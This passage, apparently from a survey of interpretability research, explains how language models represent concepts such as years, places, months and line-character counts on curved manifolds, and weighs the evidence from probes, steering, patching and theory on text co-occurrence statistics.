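Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The probe was trained on half of each set. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, so the earlier finding that the model represents time linearly still holds. But other functions were predictable too. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the five best functions at layer 16 roughly separated the decades. Their R² on held-out works, the share of variance the probe explains, ranged from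 0.34 to 0.44. For places, many of the 32 best functions picked out individual states.

In a steering test, Modell added a large multiple of φ(z) at the title's last token and asked the model for the release year. This raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. The baseline was no steering, so the test doesn't show that the curve works better than a straight line.

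The independence assumption is the weakest point. Release year isn't independent of genre or format, and a direction for "video game" or "disco" would help predict the decade even if the model had no curve for time. The method also needs a lot of data. Modell estimates that the largest models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples, or a preliminary PCA to reduce the number of dimensions. The method therefore suits years and places much better than weekdays, which have only seven values.

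### Counting dimensions

Some checks need no labels and no candidate shape. You can estimate a manifold's intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearby points. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that small scale over a manifold of dimension D, then

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−D)

On a curve, half of the ratios exceed 2. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand does, because there is so much more room just beyond the first neighbour that a second one is almost always nearby. Fitting D to the ratios from N points by maximum likelihood gives

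D = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

The formula fails on the ideal weekday circle. Each day is equally far from its two neighbours, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimate is infinite. The estimator needs many irregularly spaced points on the manifold.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the dimension of activations in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar, as well as ordinary text, and took the activation at each sentence's last token. The intrinsic dimension was around 10, but explaining 99% of the variance took around 1,000 principal components. In larger Pythia models, the number of components grew in proportion to the size of the activation vector, while the intrinsic dimension hardly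 changed.

The gap between 10 and 1,000 has causes other than curvature, so it can't be used as a measure of curvature. A 99% threshold counts many directions that carry only a little variance, whereas distances between neighbours depend mostly on the high-variance directions. A flat cloud that is wide in ten directions and thin in a thousand could therefore show a similar gap. Both numbers also describe whole collections of sentences, so they can't be used to determine whether any one concept lies on a curve.

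More recent work takes one concept at a time and compares the number of coordinates it has with the number of directions its representation spans. Bhalla and colleagues record both numbers for their artificial shapes, such as 1 and 3 for a helix and 2 and 4 for a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface. In Llama 2, Modell examined five linear functions for release date, which has one coordinate, and 32 for location, which has two. The gap for a single concept is more informative because it shows how many directions the concept uses beyond its own coordinates.

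### When the neighbourhoods aren't smooth

Estimating the dimension assumes that the points lie on a manifold, which may be false. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the token embeddings that enter the first layer. On a D-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^D, so a plot of the logarithm of this number against log r should be close to a straight line with slope D.

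Their test is more lenient than this. It allows a neighbourhood to have one dimension at small distances and another at large ones, as a thin tube does. Even so, the token embeddings of several open models frequently failed it. The test can only reject smoothness, so the tokens that passed may not have smooth neighbourhoods either.

Irregular points are a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a whole vocabulary as one curved surface and draw geodesics across it, because a geodesic through such a point may not be well defined. They are less of a problem for the curves in this section, which concern a single concept in later layers. The tokens for years, for example, could lie on a smooth curve even if the vocabulary is irregular elsewhere.

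### Clusters and lattices

The simplest alternative to a manifold is a set of clusters. In SMDS, clusters fit the seasons best, and the evidence that Llama has seven separate weekday states also supports clusters. Some researchers now fit mixtures of Gaussian distributions to activations instead of using an SAE. With a cluster model, researchers don't have to assume that the points between clusters mean anything, which is an advantage when nobody has tested those points.

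Clusters don't explain how categories relate to one another. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a description based on attributes. Each attribute m, such as "can fly", has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ, and a thing with the vector v has the attribute if

v·dₘ ≥ τₘ

The vectors that meet this condition fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of a bird shrinks the region, so the region for birds of prey lies inside the region for birds. Any two concepts have a meet, the region where the attributes of both hold, and a join, the smallest concept that includes both. A system of concepts with meets and joins is a lattice.

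Xiong tested this on WordNet categories for animals, plants, food, events and cognition in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o listed the attributes and labeled which things had them. One direction and threshold per attribute recovered these labels with F1 scores of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. Scores for predicting whether one concept includes another ranged from 57 to 77%. Xiong's method usually scored higher on this task than a simpler one based on average vectors, but for plants in Mistral 7B it scored 57% and the simpler method scored 61%.

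The evidence for half-spaces is solid, although another language model wrote the reference answers. The evidence for meets is less convincing. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", which are horses but not zebras. The graded formula may be partly responsible, because it gives a meet the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute, even though something that belongs to both concepts should have all the attributes of each.

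### Regions drawn by the last layer

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, July 2026) defines concepts as regions that the model itself determines. At the last layer, token j has the logit h·uⱼ + bⱼ, where h is the activation, uⱼ is the token's unembedding vector and bⱼ is a constant that most recent models set to zero. Token j's region contains every h for which this logit is the largest.

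These regions form what geometers call a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to its nearest centre, and the Laguerre version gives some centres a head start. To see the connection, put token j's centre at cⱼ = uⱼ/2 and give it the weight νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖uⱼ‖²/4. Then

‖h − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ = ‖h‖² − (h·uⱼ + bⱼ)

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the token with the smallest value on the left has the largest logit. This is an identity, so it needs no experimental support.

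Each token's region is convex and has flat sides, so a flat boundary separates any two tokens. A category such as "pet" is a union of regions, and a flat boundary may not separate two such unions. When the constants are zero, making h longer doesn't change which logit is largest, so the regions are cones with their tips at the origin. This fits Chris Olah's idea that meaning stays the same along each ray.

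Ma and Wolfinger trained linear probes to separate categories and compared their account, which uses Laguerre regions, with two others. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the probe confused animals with plants 11.1% of the time with Laguerre regions, 12.1% with the whitened vectors of Park and colleagues, and 14.5% with Xiong's representation. In Gemma 2 2B, the whitened vectors had the lowest error rate, 8.7%, compared with 10.8% for Laguerre regions. When the categories were shuffled, every method was wrong about half the time. The categories are clearly separable, but the differences in error rate are too small to favour any of the three accounts.

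They also use the centres and weights to score whether one concept includes another. With zero constants, their score for "j includes k" simplifies to (uⱼ·uₖ − ‖uₖ‖²)/2, which is positive when an activation pointing along k's vector gives j a higher logit than k. The score identified 73% of the relations among animals in Phi-2, compared with 56% for Xiong's method. In the tiny Pythia-70M, it identified only 45% of the relations among cognition words, below its random baseline of 54%. A positive score can't literally mean that one token's region contains another's, because the regions don't overlap.

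For earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger pass an activation through the rest of the model without letting it attend to any other token, then label it with the most probable output token. Every point in activation space therefore gets a label, including the midpoint between the activations for Monday and Thursday. A manifold is meant to describe the activations that real text produces, and the labels don't distinguish those from the midpoint.

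## Working out what a model computes with a curve

Finding a curve in a model's activations doesn't explain how the model uses it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives one of the most complete explanations so far, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text.

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to break the line when the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, and isn't given their lengths or the line width.

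The main example is a sentence about choosing a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. Its third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, and a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should output a newline instead. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The text only implies the limit. The first line has 49 characters and one more word would have made 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

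Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### A good linear probe and a rippled curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with a single direction, but also with a helix like the one for numbers, because a linear probe could predict the count from the position along the helix's axis alone.

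The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

The researchers had first seen this curve as a set of features in a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million features respond to the character count, each over its own range. At "called", for example, two are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. If you rebuild the 150 averages from these ten features' vectors alone, you get nearly the same curve, with mild kinks near each vector.

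You can therefore describe the count by listing which features are active and how strongly, or by giving a point on the curve. The two descriptions are equivalent apart from the reconstruction error. Dictionaries of three different sizes gave features with very similar ranges. This is some evidence that a larger SAE won't simply divide a curve into ever smaller pieces, although some features did split according to line width.

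### Why not one direction, or 150?

If the model stored the count along one ray, with neighbouring counts a distance δ apart, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. The model couldn't avoid long vectors by making δ very small, because δ has to exceed the noise. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before most computations, which brings the long vectors closer together. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction avoids these problems, but it uses 150 dimensions for one variable. It also puts the vector for 42 as far from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 140, so a small counting error would produce an unrelated vector.

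A better code would use vectors of similar length in a few dimensions, where neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts have unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues modelled this compromise with a simple physical system. They placed 100 points in a closed loop on a unit sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it and repels all the others.

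A plain circle is a poor solution because the point seven steps away, the first that should be repelled, still has a cosine of 0.90 with the starting point. The loop can reduce the repulsion by bending out of the circle's plane, which takes it away from each point sooner. But six dimensions offer limited room, so a loop that turns away quickly soon has to turn back. This causes the ripples, in which the cosine with the starting point drops below zero, rises above it, and may drop again as you move along the loop. The loop bends more if you add dimensions or let each point attract fewer neighbours.

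You can get the same pattern from algebra. Let θ be the angle between two points' positions on the loop, and suppose you want their similarity to be a narrow peak around θ = 0. Any such function is a sum of cosine waves, and the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the largest ones. The constant term takes one dimension and each wave takes two, so five dimensions allow a constant and two waves. For a very narrow peak their weights are equal, which gives

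s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This similarity is 1 at θ = 0, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at about 105° and 0.2 at 180°. On a plain circle, the similarity at 72° would be 0.31. Neighbouring points are also about 1.4 times as far apart as on a circle of the same radius. The extra dimensions make the counts easier to tell apart, but they also make the similarity rise again towards 180°, so two very different counts have slightly similar representations.

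The cosines between Haiku's average vectors rebound in this way. Cosine and sine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Some of the gap arises because large counts are more crowded than small ones, while the waves assume even spacing.

The physical model doesn't fully explain the curve's shape. To find the end of a line, the language model needs a linear map that slides the curve along itself, moving each count to the position of a slightly larger one. The cosine-wave construction has such a map, and Haiku's curve roughly does too, but a loop that only balances the forces generally doesn't. Efficient packing may therefore be only part of the reason for the shape. Other researchers derive similar ripples from the statistics of text.

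### Several heads build the count

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query and key matrices. Five heads in Haiku's first layer do most of the early counting. Each attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens.

One of the heads attends to the newline for about four tokens, and while it does, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20. After that, its output points towards about 40, because the line must then have about eight tokens of about five characters each. The head also corrects this estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

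Each head's output lies nearly along a single line, and the curve appears only when you add the outputs. One head couldn't produce the curve alone, because its output is a weighted average of linearly mapped inputs and can't curve much unless the inputs already do. The heads switch over at different distances from the newline, so each contributes a different part of the curve. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

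### Rotating one curve against another

At each newline, the model uses a second curve to store the width of the line that has just ended. An attention head that the researchers call a boundary head then compares the current count with this width. Its attention score is the dot product of a query computed from the count and a key computed from the width.

If each number lay on a single line, the score for count i and width k would be proportional to i × k. It would keep growing with the count, and nothing special would happen near the width. On a circle, the comparison is easy. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees. The score is then

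cos(2k − 2i − 10), with angles in degrees

and it is largest when k − i = 5. The head responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width.

Haiku's heads do something close to this. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe vectors for count and width is highest when the two numbers are equal, but it reaches only about 0.25. After the boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine reaches almost 1, and it peaks where the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

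One boundary head can't distinguish all the distances. In the toy example, 2 and 8 remaining characters give the same score because they are equally far from 5. Haiku's first boundary head has a similar problem with 5 and 17. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies most over its own range of distances, and the sum of the outputs traces an evenly spaced curve. Two principal components explain 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

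### Deciding whether the word fits

Late in the model, the activations contain both the space left, i, and the length of the likely next word, j. These lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and neither curve bends much over the range from 1 to 15. If you treat them as straight, the relevant part of the activation is ia + jb, where a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. Its dot product with b − a is

(ia + jb)·(b − a) = j − i

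and the model should break the line when this is positive. In the aluminum prompt, i is 8 and j is 9, counting the space. The right angle isn't strictly necessary, since a suitable probe could correct for an overlap between a and b, as in the toy model of cats and happiness.

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a flat boundary to the averages in three dimensions. On real text, the boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen position without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word. The account is less complete here than for the earlier steps, since it doesn't cover words made up of several tokens or cases where several words of different lengths are likely.

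### Removing, replacing and fooling the count

The researchers removed the count subspace from one early layer to check that Haiku uses it. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt. At the last token, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

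h → h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made a matching change at the preceding token and repeated this in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the removal test because different points on the curve had the expected effects. But they compared the six-dimensional patch with the full average vectors, not with a patch along one direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the curvature matters.

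Gupta and colleagues found separate weekday states instead of a continuous ring, and they want researchers to test other proposed manifolds for continuity. The character count is a more promising candidate for a continuous manifold than weekdays. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to choose among all 150 counts, and its typical error was about 5 characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap a good deal.

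Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make the model err. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark a place other than a newline from which to start counting, and some heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@" in such text. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of any line, it drew these heads' attention away from the newlines and disrupted the model's prediction. They call this a visual illusion.

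They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code or delimiters, and sequences that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to lower it more. This supports the account of what those heads do, but it doesn't show whether the count lies on a curve or a straight line.

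### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The accuracy column shows how often each model's top prediction was a newline where the line should break.

| Model | Accuracy | Best layer for a linear probe | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
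|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a compact representation of the count, although it appears later than in Haiku. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the largest GPT-2 does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410M. Probe results can also be a poor guide to performance, since the count is slightly easier to read from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one breaks lines correctly much more often.

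T-Tech also found dictionary features that respond to a limited range of positions, as in Haiku. The automatically generated descriptions of these features often omitted their role in counting, so it would be hard to find the mechanism by reading the descriptions.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, went beyond T-Tech's correlations by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B. Three principal components accounted for 96.8% of the variance between the model's average activations for different counts. Removing them at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

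Todd and colleagues also gave evidence that the curve is much less regular than the word "helix" suggests. In text wrapped at 150 characters, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, a period T-Tech had also found. But when Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve didn't make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 69% to 18%. The apparent period may therefore partly reflect the range of counts in the data.

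Next, they trained a small add-on to the model's early layers to push the activations at layer 5 towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct outputs. If the curve matters for line breaking, bringing it closer to a helix should improve the line breaks. They compared this with several other training targets, on widths up to 300.

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
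| Ideal helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, spread out slightly | 9.0 |
| Circle without the straight axis | 8.2 |
| The count along one direction | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Correct outputs (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |

The helix was the best internal target, but a single direction achieved about 90% of its improvement. The training also changed more than the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error never fell below 12.9. The evidence that Llama needs the precise curve to count characters is therefore fairly weak. The shape mattered more when they trained the same model on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Circular targets raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, while evenly spaced points on lines raised it to 61%.

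These two replications concern how models store the count, while a third reproduced the comparison between two curves. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, and found three attention heads in one layer that track how much of the sentence is left. They then gave the model several random strings of equal length. The heads' keys for the length of earlier strings lay on one curve, and their queries for the position in the current string on a similar one. For two of the heads, the keys and queries aligned best when position and length were roughly equal, and their cosine similarity rebounded at larger differences, as in Haiku.

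To test whether the model uses the stored length, Dunefsky and colleagues took activations from the ends of strings of 10 to 24 characters and patched them into prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters. The model then usually ended the next string near the shorter length. The same heads are active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles and cells in text tables. The study used a different model and different tasks from the Haiku study, but it isn't a fully independent replication because two of its three researchers had worked on the earlier one.

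### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a list of dictionary features can describe a computation correctly and still be needlessly complicated. They call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax". If there are ten features for the count and ten for the width, describing how one boundary head compares them could take a hundred pairwise interactions. Geometrically, the head rotates one curve against another by a fixed offset. This description is shorter and shows why the same head works for every width.

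It took a lot of work to find, though. The researchers first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They trained probes on quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the width to be stored only at newlines. They learned which variables to look for from the dictionary features, which themselves made sense only after tests on the specially wrapped text. Once they knew the variable, they could label every token with its exact value, which would be much harder for a concept such as irony. They relied entirely on features for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, including the choice of "aluminum".

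The claim that geometry simplifies this computation is convincing, but it doesn't show that geometry would simplify most others. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general method.

The simplification also needed little differential geometry. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging and PCA, and followed it through the model with matrix multiplications and dot products. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) objects that some recent work speaks of manifolds without recovering geodesics, curvature or topology. Gurnee and colleagues recovered an explicit curve and the maps that act on it, but they didn't compute a geodesic or a curvature tensor. The tensor would have been zero, because a curve bends only relative to the space around it.

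Thinking about that bending still helped the researchers. After finding the first boundary head, whose output was almost a straight line, they correctly predicted that the model would need more boundary heads to produce a curved estimate of the space remaining.

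## Predicting the shape from the statistics of text

If you try enough shapes on a set of activations, one will usually fit fairly well. You can check the fit against a prediction made without looking at the activations. Theorists have derived such predictions from the training procedure and from how often words appear near each other in text.

### Why training favours straight lines

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why u("queen") − u("king") and u("woman") − u("man") point the same way, where u(w) is the unembedding vector of the word w. They studied a simplified version of next-word prediction in which each word is described by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of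 a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

One explanation uses contexts that leave gender open. Let h be the last activation for such a context. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are h·(u("queen") − u("king")). If gender is independent of every other concept, the log-odds of female over male are the same whatever the other concepts are, which gives

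h·(u("queen") − u("king")) = h·(u("woman") − u("man"))

for every such h. The two differences can then differ only in directions at right angles to all these activations. But independence is a strong assumption. Texts about nurses and texts about miners, for example, give different odds for gender.

The other explanation uses contexts that settle gender and doesn't need independence. If a context settles that the next word is female, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-word prediction, keeps pushing the logits apart. Write v for u("queen") − u("king"), and h_f and h_m for the activations after contexts that settle on female and male. The relevant part of the loss is roughly

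exp(−v·h_f) + exp(v·h_m)

Under gradient descent, v keeps growing, and its direction converges to the one that separates h_f from h_m by the widest margin. That direction depends only on h_f and h_m, so u("woman") − u("man") converges to the same direction.

The proof covers only a small part of real training. It holds the activations fixed, includes only contexts that determine gender and no other concept, and assumes that each word matches exactly one combination of concepts. Jiang and colleagues also proved a version in which the activations change, but that proof requires special starting values. In their simulations, however, with three to seven concepts that depended on each other at random, the word differences for a single concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with matching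 word differences than with unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations.

The theory also offers a reason why Euclidean angles reflect meaning fairly well in Llama 2. Gradient descent tends to align each concept's direction among activations with its direction among unembedding vectors, which makes unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal. The theory doesn't explain why the Euclidean inner product failed in Gemma-2B, and it can't predict a curve because every concept in it has only two values.

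### Facts that often appear together

Some relations are much more linear than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training text explains the difference. They looked for a linear map from a subject to the model's answer. For musicians and their instruments, if s is the middle-layer activation at "Miles Davis", then Ws + b should be close to the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". They estimated the matrix W and vector b from eight examples per relation. Then they used the map to edit the activations of other subjects and measured causality, the share of edits that switched the model to the intended answer, such as "guitar".

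Across 24 relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same stretch of training text, higher than its correlation with the frequency of the subject or the answer alone. The models tested were GPT-J and OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In OLMo this also held early in training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

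A model can also give correct answers about a relation without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

These results are correlations, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. Lee and colleagues list as open questions whether co-occurrence causes linearity and whether it is the only factor. A direct test would be to add enough text about stars to the training data for the pairs to pass the threshold, then retrain the model.

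### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The proofs by Jiang and colleagues, like those by Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, so they don't explain why probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that the nonlinear representations in their survey come most often from the last layer. Researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers give better representations in general, but these don't explain why those representations would be more linear.

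*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives an informal argument that does apply to the middle layers. Linear operations are a large part of how each layer feeds the next, so a model should benefit from representing a concept in a form that lets later layers compute many useful functions of it linearly.

This argument favours linear readouts, but it gives no reason for a concept's values to lie along a straight line. Suppose a concept has a value z between 0 and 1, and later layers need both z and z². If the points lie evenly along a straight line, every linear readout has the form az + b, so none gives z². If the points are (z, z²), they lie on a parabola, and a linear readout can recover either quantity. Curving a concept's representation through more dimensions can therefore make more functions of the concept linearly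 readable.

### From cosine similarity to distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. If the values are years, the distance could be the number of years between them. If they are dates without a year, it could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the calendar. A feature that is either present or absent has a single value.

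They treat an activation as a sum of features, each with a strength and a unit vector. They first assume that each value z of a feature has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. They call the set of these vectors the feature's representation manifold. It has the same topology as the feature, so dates of the year form a closed loop, a range of years forms an open curve, and the seven weekdays form seven separate points. The assumption doesn't determine how much the loop or curve bends.

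To say something about lengths, they also assume that similarity depends only on distance when two values are close. If z and z′ are a small distance d apart, then

cosine of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Because these are unit vectors, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine, which gives

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

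A small step d in the feature therefore becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0))·d on the manifold. A path's length is the sum of its steps, so every path's length is multiplied by the same factor, and the shortest path on the manifold corresponds to the shortest path between the two feature values.

Geodesic distance can therefore capture differences in angle that straight-line distance misses. On the rippled loop with similarity (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, for example, points 105° apart are 1.58 apart in a straight line, but points on opposite sides of the loop are only 1.26 apart. Distance along the loop is √2 times the angle in radians, which gives 2.59 and 4.44 for the same pairs.

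Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours and dates in an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and on 20th-century years in GPT-2 small. They estimated distances along a manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates, but the evidence for colours was weak.

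The years were in almost perfect order, but the lengths between them didn't match the number of years, because recent years were more spread out. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the result needs confirmation on another model. A natural test would move the reference year to that model's release date.

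The measurements are also fragile. One false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin the estimated lengths. The text embeddings matched simple distances only after PCA had reduced them to a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure of their own.

### Twelve months and a circulant matrix

Modell and colleagues assume that similarity depends on distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the text itself. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear together. The matrix

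Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that training such a model roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible.

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry, c₁, as November and December. January's row is

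c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, c₅, c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁

and each later row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and you can find its eigenvectors without knowing the values of c. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

Number the months j from 0 to 11, and try the vector with entries vⱼ = cos(30°kj) for a whole number k. Multiplying it by M adds up contributions from all twelve months. The months d places before and after month j both have the weight c_d, and together they contribute

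c_d [cos(30°k(j + d)) + cos(30°k(j − d))] = 2c_d cos(30°kd) · cos(30°kj)

The last factor is vⱼ, and nothing else on the right depends on j. M therefore multiplies the whole vector by a single number:

λ_k = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(30°k) + 2c₂ cos(60°k) + … + 2c₅ cos(150°k) + c₆ cos(180°k)

The same steps work for sines and give the same λ_k. Each k from 1 to 5 therefore has a sine and cosine pair, which places month j on a circle at the point

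√(λ_k/6) · (cos(30°kj), sin(30°kj))

For example, suppose co-occurrence halves with each extra month of separation, and we add the contributions from both directions around the year. Then c₀ to c₆ are about 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03.

| k, turns per year | λ_k | Radius | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 13% |
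| 4 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | ±0.17, one coordinate | 4% |

The k = 0 case gives every month the same value, so PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The two leading components put the months in order around a circle. The third adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle that researchers call a Pringle. The remaining components add faster and smaller ripples, like those in the physical model of repelling points. The circle would be perfectly flat only if co-occurrence followed a single cosine wave. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension, which the earlier two-dimensional plots could not show.

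Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the twelve-month case on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average matrix entry for all pairs of months with the same interval explained 87% of the variance in the individual entries, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The predicted positions in the first four components matched the word vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

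The statistics of text alone would lead you to expect a circle that matches this prediction, so finding one isn't evidence that the model computes with it. This may be why GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months even though it can't do arithmetic on days and months.

### When should years lie on a straight line?

The same matrix shows why the years lie on a curve rather than a straight line. If C(Δ) is the co-occurrence of two words an interval Δ apart, the squared distance between their vectors is 2(C(0) − C(Δ)). In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls quickly as the interval grows and then levels off, roughly exponentially, so the distances level off too. If the years were equally spaced along a straight line, the squared distance would grow with the square of the interval, and co-occurrence would have to fall slowly at first and then faster and faster.

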